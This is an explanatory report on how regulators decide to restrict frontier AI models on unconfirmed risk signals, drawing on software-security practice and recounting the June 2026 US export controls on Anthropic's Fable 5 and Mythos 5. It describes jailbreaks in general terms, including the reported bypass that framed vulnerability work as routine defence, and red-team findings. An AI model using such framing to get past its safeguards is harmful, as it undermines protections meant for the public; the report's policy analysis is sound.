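# How regulators decide whether to restrict AI models before a danger is confirmed

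## Risk signals, confirmed vulnerabilities and the two ways to be wrong

Regulators sometimes have to decide whether to restrict an artificial intelligence (AI) model before anyone has shown that it does harm. These are usually frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Some of them can find flaws in software or write code that exploits those flaws, and either skill would be useful to an attacker. A regulator may have a worrying test result, or a report that someone got around a model's protections, but no victim and no newly discovered flaw. A result or report of this kind is a risk signal, which suggests that a model may be dangerous but does not prove harm. A limit that a government puts on a model's release or use at that stage is a precautionary restriction. The United States imposed one in June 2026, when it placed export controls on two models because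 of a report. Their developer, Anthropic, disputes the report's importance in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Some people want governments to restrict AI models on early signals of danger, and others want them to wait for demonstrated harm. A third group would set trigger thresholds in advance, meaning test results or events that oblige a developer or regulator to act. Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from software security, a field with long experience in deciding when a suspected danger counts as real.

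### How software security confirms a flaw

In software security, a vulnerability is a defect in a particular product. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2025) define it as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that an attacker can read data, alter it or knock the system offline. In a typical case, a program copies a visitor's text into a block of memory too small to hold it, and the overflow lets the visitor run commands on the machine.

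Confirmation begins when whoever found a defect reports it, and the product's maker then tries to reproduce the failure. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, treats a report as a claim to check, because some reports are vague, mistaken or exaggerated. When staff cannot recreate the conditions, CERT/CC advises them to weigh the reporter's reputation and the damage that would follow if the claim were true, and not to dismiss a serious report merely because it is unexpected. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, describes the later steps, in which the maker assesses severity, develops a fix and publishes a record.

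That record carries an identifier from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a voluntary international catalogue of publicly disclosed flaws. Software makers, research groups and national response teams can obtain authority to assign identifiers. The CVE Program tells them to assign one if they have "reasonable evidence" that a vulnerability exists, the flaw is public or soon will be, and the product falls within their remit. Flaws that can be fixed independently get separate identifiers. An assigner that still cannot decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning an identifier, and can withdraw the record later.

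The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Under its third version, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. The base score covers only the innate characteristics of the flaw, not whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a given organisation depends on the product. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, therefore states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". It also says that if a vendor gives no details at all, the database's analysts assume the worst and enter 10.0. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, has stopped routinely adding its own score when the organisation that assigned the vulnerability its identifier has already supplied one. It made this change after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026).

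None of this shows that anyone has used the flaw. A much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, covers flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of exploitation in the wild, and a clear remedy such as an update. A real attacker's failed attempt counts as exploitation, even against a decoy machine, but a proof of concept, which is code showing that an attack would work, does not. The catalogue has legal force inside the US government. In June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank their repairs by four things: how exposed the system is, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Agencies must fix flaws that are bad on all four counts within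 three days, according to *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026).

Attackers exploit only a small share of confirmed flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs in 2026 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI, and says the share that attackers exploit has held steady at about 1.4%. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) gives similar findings from Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, which found that published flaws rose 105% in a year and additions to the known-exploited list rose 37%. The 37% rise is still large, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era*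 (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

### Why a dangerous model does not fit the scheme

A CVE record has to name at least one affected product and a type of weakness. The worry about a frontier model, by contrast, concerns a general ability to find or use flaws in products that nobody can list beforehand. Updating the software in those products would not remove that ability.

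AI products can contain ordinary vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program forbids assigners from basing a decision solely on the fact that the technology is AI. But its rules have no category for a model's general abilities, and two of them suggest that such a category would fit badly. General-purpose malicious code must not count as a vulnerability, so the catalogue excludes even tools that exist only for attack. Evading a detector should not count either, unless the product explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. On that reading, many ways of getting around a model's protections would never receive an identifier, even if they worried a government.

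The number of new flaws a model finds is not enough to decide whether to restrict it. According to Cornelißen's account of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work, VulnCheck credits the company with 442 CVEs up to 9 November 2026. Each is a confirmed vulnerability that a product's maintainers were given a chance to repair, but the same ability would be dangerous in an intruder's hands. Conversely, a model that found only known flaws in one test might find new ones in the next.

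The danger a model poses in practice also depends on its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving dangerous help. Developers train models to refuse some requests. They also run classifiers, smaller automated systems that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, such as writing one exploit for one flaw, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of behaviours, such as helping with almost any kind of intrusion.

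Anthropic also describes a milder kind of jailbreak. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a buffer, and a jailbreak may get through only to those. Knowing that someone has jailbroken a model is therefore of little use without knowing what the model produced. The company concedes that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on such findings, and it has begun drafting a severity scale with other firms.

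### From weak signals to strong ones

A regulator may have several kinds of evidence about a model, listed below roughly from weakest to strongest. The examples are hypothetical.

1. A developer warning: a company announces that its unreleased model finds software flaws better than most experts do.
2. A benchmark score: the model solves nine in ten of a standard set of hacking exercises.
3. A jailbreak report: an outside researcher sends in a prompt that gets exploit code past the classifier.
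4. A red-team result: specialists whom the developer or a government has asked to attack the model spend two weeks on it and obtain a complete, working intrusion.
5. A near miss: a bank's staff stop an intrusion that the model had helped to plan.
6. Confirmed misuse: investigators trace a successful attack to someone who used the model to carry it out.

A company's warning is the weakest signal because it is only a statement, and the company may gain from seeming either careful or powerful. A benchmark gives a repeatable score, but it measures performance on exercises rather than in attacks on defended systems. Jailbreak reports and red-team results show what people can extract from the model. Red-teamers usually search more systematically than people who report jailbreaks, and they can say how hard they tried. Near misses involve a real target. Confirmed misuse is the closest counterpart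 to an entry in the known-exploited catalogue, though it is not strictly a risk signal because the harm has already happened.

The order is only a rough guide, because a universal jailbreak that government testers have reproduced is better evidence than a near miss known from one anonymous account. The steps also provide evidence about different things. A benchmark measures a model's ability, and a jailbreak reveals a weakness in its safeguards. Misuse is evidence about both, and it also shows that somebody is willing to do harm.

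### What a regulator can do about a signal

The mildest response is for the regulator to ask the developer for information, such as its test records or its account of an incident, which users don't notice. Extra testing goes further because government or independent evaluators examine the model themselves, and this may delay a launch.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small vetted group and widens access later. Anthropic did something similar when it gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few partners for defensive work and released Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, to the public. A regulator can also press for added safeguards, such as a new classifier, on a model already in general use. People then keep the model but lose some legitimate uses along with the dangerous ones.

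Suspension stops access until someone has resolved the doubt. Recall withdraws the model, including copies customers already have, either permanently or until the developer has replaced it. If a model runs only on the developer's own computers, suspension and recall are technically much alike, because the developer can switch it off. If anyone can download the model's files, a regulator can forbid further distribution but has no practical way to retrieve every copy.

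Circumstances can change this ranking too. Staged release is a light measure before launch, but if a regulator imposes it on a model that millions already use, nearly all of them lose access, which is harsher than adding a safeguard.

### False alarms and misses

A regulator working from incomplete evidence can be wrong in two ways. It can restrict a model that turns out not to pose the feared danger (a false alarm), or it can leave a dangerous model unrestricted because it judged the evidence too weak (a miss).

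| | The model poses the feared danger | The model does not pose it |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator restricts it | Correct restriction | False alarm |
| The regulator leaves it alone | Miss | Correct decision not to restrict |

Lowering one error usually raises the other. Suppose that a regulator examines 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and scores the evidence against each from 0 to 100. Dangerous models tend to score higher, but the two groups overlap because a harmless model can look alarming in a test and a dangerous one can look safe. If the regulator restricts every model that scores 50 or more, it might catch 9 of the 10 dangerous models (one miss) but also restrict 30 of the 90 harmless ones (30 false alarms). If it raises the threshold to 80, false alarms might fall to 4 while misses rise to 5.

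If regulators require stronger evidence before restricting a model, they will restrict fewer safe models but leave more dangerous ones available. Requiring weaker evidence has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, because a more accurate test makes it easier to tell dangerous models from safe ones. But that evidence takes time to gather, and the model is either restricted or available in the meantime.

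The same trade-off applies to classifiers. Anthropic says it widened the safety margin for blocking requests to Fable 5 so that fewer harmful ones would get through, knowing that this would also block more harmless ones. A classifier it later trained to stop one reported jailbreak flagged ordinary coding and debugging work more often.

In software security, the amount of evidence required depends on the purpose. A doubtful flaw still gets a CVE identifier, but a flaw enters the known-exploited catalogue only with evidence of a real attack. A likely reason is that a needless identifier wastes a little reading time, while a needless catalogue entry can send staff across the whole government to do urgent repairs. An AI regulator could in principle require less evidence to request documents than to suspend a model.

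In practice, nobody has figures as exact as those in the invented example. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, a student paper that draws on the regulation scholar Julia Black, argues that some AI technologies present deep uncertainty rather than "risk", because nobody can calculate the probability or size of a bad outcome. Even hindsight may not show whether a decision was right. A suspended model does no damage whether or not it was dangerous, so a false alarm can look like a success. A miss can also go unnoticed if investigators never connect an attack with the model used in it.

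### Marginal risk

Using the table also requires agreement on what "dangerous" means. One measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. If a free program can already produce an exploit, a new model that produces the same one adds little risk, at least on that task. Anthropic made a similar argument about the June report, saying that weaker models could reproduce its exploit demonstration.

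Two officials can accept every test result and still put the same case in different cells of the table if they measure risk differently. Suppose a model gives attackers real help, but no more than they could get elsewhere. An official who considers only marginal risk would call a restriction on that model a false alarm, while one who considers the total help the model gives may call it correct.

Regulators also need a baseline for the comparison, and the choice is not obvious. A model that can do no more than older tools may still add to the danger by letting unskilled people do the same things, or by doing them a thousand times a day. If regulators compare each new model only with the one released just before it, every increase in danger can look small while the total increase over a few years is large. Comparing every model with the tools available at a fixed earlier date avoids this problem,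 but regulators may then restrict a model for abilities that attackers can get elsewhere, which removes little of the danger.

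## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US Department of Commerce barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, three days after launching them. The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

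The order's immediate trigger was a jailbreak report from Amazon researchers. Nobody had publicly tied Fable 5 to an attack or to a newly discovered flaw. The controls lasted 18 days, and officials and the company still disagree about whether they were justified.

### Relations before the launch

Anthropic had released its first Mythos model in April, but only to its Glasswing partners, because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the group grew. The first partners were twelve American technology and financial firms, including Amazon and Microsoft, followed by about 40 US software companies. The administration then approved a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad. Later, Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications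 company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

Anthropic revoked that firm's access. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened export controls over the matter a couple of weeks before the June order, though a source close to Anthropic said the company acted without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, part of the government wanted a restriction before Amazon's report existed.

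Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, denies that this dispute had anything to do with the order.

The US government could examine Fable 5 before the launch. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that it expected narrower jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

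It is less clear whether the government agreed to the release. Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had approved it. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source, who said only that Anthropic had notified the government several times and the government did not object. An executive order of June 2 had set up only a voluntary review, so the company may not have needed formal approval.

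### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on June 9. That week researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a way around its safeguards. Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government on June 11.

Accounts of how that happened differ. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but added that the cyber abilities of all frontier models worried him. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback (Cai and Haslett, 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called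 senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials met to decide what to do. They then held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a broad jailbreak, but Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded.

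The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. as a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or making it available to a foreign national anywhere, under threat of criminal and civil penalties. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not cover American citizens, but access was suspended for everyone because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

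iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick's reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models or obtain them by diversion. Anthropic says the letter contained no specific details of the concern, and a Bloomberg account in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) found that Lutnick gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Export-control specialists questioned whether the department had the legal power to issue the order.

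### Two accounts of the same Friday

Officials blamed Anthropic for what happened. One told Fox Business that the company had handled the problem recklessly and damaged the government's trust in it (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Sacks was more specific, writing on X that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti's (2026) report for Semafor, quotes his post at length. Anthropic and people close to it dispute nearly all of these claims.

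| Point at issue | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| What the government asked for | To fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Sacks, whom Nolan cites | Only to take the model down within 90 minutes, a source told Fox Business |
| How Anthropic replied | Amodei said the risk was not serious and refused a fix, Sacks wrote in the post that Albergotti reports | The company never refused to fix anything, the source told Fox Business |
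| What the bypass opened up | The full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, officials told Fox Business | Nothing specific to Mythos, in the words of Anthropic's June 12 statement a "minor" kind of finding |
| What evidence there was | Officials ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof", one told Cai and Haslett | Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence |
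| Whether China was involved | The White House partly acted on a suspicion that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, a source told Albergotti | The White House never raised this in the talks, a spokesperson told Albergotti |

The officials and Anthropic also disagree about how hard Amodei was to reach. Officials said Anthropic had told them he was at a wellness retreat. A company spokesperson called that "absolutely false".

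Much of this testimony comes from anonymous sources on both sides, and both sides had something to defend, though Sacks gave his version on the record and Anthropic published its main claims under its own name. Their accounts of the company's reply differ less than they seem to. Amodei evidently argued that the finding was not serious, and Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials first asked. Officials could have taken that as a refusal to act even if Anthropic never ruled out a repair. Anthropic's eventual remedy was a newly trained classifier, which it probably could not have built and tested in 90 minutes.

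Some officials gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. On the night of the order, one told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. Another said that rival models did not pose the same threat because none surpassed Mythos's level. Both arguments are about how capable the underlying model is. Blocking one way around the safeguards would not answer them, since someone might find another.

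The government came closest to explaining the order in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that other parts of the department handled such assessments, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government published neither its reasons for the order nor an assessment that outsiders could compare with Amazon's report.

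### What the Amazon report contained

Most of what outsiders know about the report's contents comes from Anthropic and from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She helped write the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department, which issued the order.

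In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris says that the researchers tested Fable 5, Mythos and another Anthropic model, an Opus. They used open-source code with flaws that already had CVE identifiers, and new code in which they had planted flaws. Broadly, the bypass presented security analysis as routine defensive work. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the models' output into scripts for testing fixes.

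Moussouris concluded that the technique did not bypass the safeguards. Software defenders need a model to find a flaw, repair it and check the repair, and in her view blocking that behaviour would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026), writing in *Fortune*, points out that a model has to locate a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could potentially use the same process to find weaknesses. But he notes that the technique, as Moussouris described it, did not unlock the ability that had made Mythos notable, which was to find several flaws and chain them into a whole attack without human help.

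Anthropic's first statement described a small number of minor, relatively simple and previously known vulnerabilities. Its later account, published on June 30, added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. That is a stronger sign of danger than a list of known bugs because it is a step closer to an attack. How much it matters depends on whether an attacker could have got the same code elsewhere.

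Anthropic tried to answer that by giving the tasks to other models. It reports that many less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested reproduced the single exploit demonstration. There were eight:

- Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, all from Anthropic
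- GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, from OpenAI
- Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot AI

Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so if the result is right, the demonstration did not depend on Fable 5's special abilities. What Amazon's researchers extracted would then have posed very little marginal risk, because models already on the market could produce much the same thing.

Anthropic had a large stake in these findings, and it ran the retest itself and commissioned the outside review. The technical case against the order therefore rests on evidence from one interested party and a reviewer it chose. This doesn't mean that the retest or the review is wrong, and someone with Amazon's report could check the retest fairly easily. News stories that repeat the conclusion add less support than they appear to. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* says that the reported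 abilities were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge, but the detailed public accounts come from Anthropic and Moussouris. More than 100 security professionals signed a letter opposing the controls, though Moussouris says the colleagues who joined her had not yet read the paper.

The retest also compares the models only on what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5. A determined attacker might have applied the same technique to harder targets, where the stronger model would have had a bigger advantage. Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but neither its account nor Moussouris's describes an attempt to push the technique further than Amazon did.

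Less public evidence supports the officials' claim. They said that the workaround unlocked the stronger model's full cyber abilities and that five companies besides Amazon had found it. If demonstrated, that would have been close to a universal jailbreak for cyber work, and it would have made Anthropic's comparison with weaker models largely irrelevant. The government has released neither such a demonstration nor whatever the NSA concluded when it looked at Amazon's findings.

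### The claim about classified systems

On June 11, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. Warner was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced models before release. The story spread while the models were offline.

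An official later corrected the claim. The official, who spoke anonymously to AP for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours during a test with Anthropic, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

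Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives a similar account, in which a US official told The Economist's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. The work was a red-team exercise on internal networks. Joshi had quoted Warner in an article, and people on social media turned the quotation into a story that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI* reports Joshi's correction, in which he wrote that Mythos surely depended on other tools and very particular conditions, and that he should have added caveats.

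Even in the corrected version, finding weaknesses in classified systems within hours is impressive, and it helps explain why officials were nervous about Mythos. But it has little bearing on Amazon's report. The testers had authorised access through Glasswing, whereas the question about Fable 5 was whether a member of the public could get past its safeguards. The testers were also probably using an earlier version of Mythos, since Mythos 5 came out only two days before Warner spoke. There is no public evidence that the exercise prompted the order.

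### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff travelled to Washington on the weekend after the shutdown and met Commerce officials on Monday, June 15. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, the government wanted safeguards that no one could bypass, which many AI security specialists consider impossible with current methods. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday but later resumed, and Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took a leading part while Amodei stayed in the background. People familiar with the talks said this arrangement reduced the friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

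On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for organisations on an approved list, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had had access through Glasswing earlier in the month. Foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations could use the model. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were now in place for these partners, but Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time.

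On June 30, the department withdrew the controls on both models. In a public post, Lutnick cited his export bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations, as it had been before the order, and Anthropic continued to work with the government on restoring access for its other Glasswing partners.

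Anthropic's June 30 post describes what it had changed and what it had promised:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.
- It accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.
- CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says the centre's researchers agree that they are "extraordinarily strong".
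- The government will get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Its evaluators can test both the abilities and the safeguards before a broad release, with Anthropic staff working alongside them.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, share the safeguards it builds in response, and supply its reports on attackers before publishing them.

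The company also promised computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research, and opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5.

Lutnick's letter describes the agreement in broader terms. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report for Reuters that the department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic fails to keep its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), observes that the letter does not define what would count as grounds for doing so. The letter also does not guarantee Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

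The new classifier complicates both sides' arguments. Moussouris had said that no one could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did largely block the reported technique, so some kind of fix was possible, but it led to refused requests, much as she had predicted. Anthropic also maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. If so, the fix may mainly have made Fable 5 less useful, with little gain in safety.

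### What remains disputed

The largest gap is the evidence behind the order. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on June 18 in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which technical evaluations and red-team reports the order was based on, whether other available models had the same abilities, and whether the department had shown Anthropic the facts and given it a chance to fix the problem. The same day, Duncan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* that the government had offered "no official explanation" for the move. Kessler referred to an evaluation in July testimony but did not say what was in it.

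CAISI's researchers reportedly found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with the officials' claim that a workaround had given access to all of Mythos's capabilities. This makes it harder to guess what the missing evidence is. However, Anthropic is the source for CAISI's verdict, and safeguards that are strong on average can still have one serious hole.

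It is also unclear which danger the government was responding to. A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not obviously justify restricting Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Concern about foreign access would better explain that restriction, and it would fit the way the models returned, with Mythos 5 going first to a list of American institutions. The earlier dispute over the Korean company and the reported suspicion of Chinese access are also consistent with this explanation. Amazon's report may have been the last in a series of concerns. Or officials may have been concerned mainly about the jailbreak and restricted Mythos 5 because it was the same underlying model.

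On the published evidence, the order looks like a false alarm, at least if marginal risk is the measure, because eight other models could produce the most worrying output in the report. That judgment could change if the government disclosed a broader jailbreak or proof that a hostile group had used one. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process "grounded in technical facts", but says this order did not meet that standard.

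The two sides also have not publicly agreed on what would justify another order. In August, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote to the administration that real security concerns may have prompted its action, but they objected to a process that neither companies nor customers could predict. Their questions included how officials would distinguish among an isolated jailbreak, a weakness that a developer can repair, and an ability too dangerous to leave available. The June 30 settlement does not explain how to make these distinctions.

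## Other restrictions imposed before a danger was confirmed

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was unusually severe, but developers have withheld or restricted their own models over unconfirmed dangers since at least 2019. Governments have imposed such restrictions since at least 2023, when Italy briefly blocked ChatGPT. The table lists eleven other cases by date. Its last column covers only the danger that prompted each restriction.

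| Case | Who acted | Signal | Means | Duration | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | Text fluent enough for fake news and spam | Smaller versions first | About nine months | Largely refuted for this model |
| DeepSeek app in Italy, January 2025 | Data protection authority | Poor answers about users' data | Order to stop processing Italians' data | No end date | Partly confirmed by regulators elsewhere |
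| DeepSeek app in South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek, on the privacy regulator's advice | Doubts about data sent to third parties | Halt to new downloads | About ten weeks | Confirmed: transfers abroad without consent |
| DeepSeek on government devices, from January 2025 | Australia, Taiwan, several US states and others | Data stored in China | Ban on official devices | No end date | Chinese state access never publicly tested |
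| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Anthropic | Tests could not rule out help with weapons | Added safeguards | Open-ended | Never settled |
| ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, from July 2025 | OpenAI | Possible help to novices with biological weapons | "High" rating, added safeguards | Open-ended | Never settled |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | OpenAI | Possible automation of cyberattacks | "High" rating, added safeguards | Open-ended | Never settled |
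| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic | Thousands of serious flaws found | Access for vetted defenders only | Two months, until the public got a safeguarded successor | Ability confirmed, effect of open release never tested |
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, April 2026 | White House | Fear of misuse, shortage of computing power | Objection to the company's plan | About five weeks | Never publicly tested |
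| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Strong cyber abilities | About 20 approved customers at first | 13 days | Still open when the restriction ended |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Google | Strong cyber abilities | Vetted defenders first | 13 days | Still open when the restriction ended |

GPT-2 is the oldest case and the easiest to judge. OpenAI worried that people would use this language model to mass-produce spam, abuse and fake news, so it published a small version in February 2019 and larger ones in May, August and November. By November it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers from Brown University had meanwhile published their own copy of the full model, so withholding it no longer prevented much. OpenAI was more wrong about GPT-2 than about language models in general, since people later used stronger ones to write spam and propaganda.

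### Extra safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's models

Some restrictions leave everyone with access to the model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections that its safety policy required only for models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 could do this, but it could no longer rule it out as it had for every earlier model.

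Anthropic placed restrictions on Opus 4 partly because of a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the model's help scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Drafting a plan is far from making a weapon, and the trial could not measure how much the model would help with laboratory work. Anthropic tightened security against theft of the model's files and added classifiers aimed at a narrow range of weapons-related requests, and most users probably never noticed either change.

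OpenAI reasoned similarly two months later. Its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI applied that rating to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. It then treated GPT-5 as High too (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2025). In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity, again without definitive evidence that the model could automate an attack from start to finish. Verified security professionals could apply for fuller access.

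OpenAI's later tests are relevant to the cyber rating but don't settle it. In June 2026, OpenAI tested a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the Chromium and Firefox browsers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model found bugs and the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. That result concerned "Critical", the level above High, and browsers are among the best-defended programs. A model that fails to exploit them could still be a serious threat to a poorly protected hospital. OpenAI also concedes that thresholds based on benchmarks "cannot capture every way a model may be used".

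### The first release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic went much further and withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected less careful developers to have models with the same skills soon. Nolan (2026) reported on launch day that the company feared large-scale AI-driven attacks would become more likely that year. Anthropic therefore let only about 50 organisations in Glasswing use the model, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

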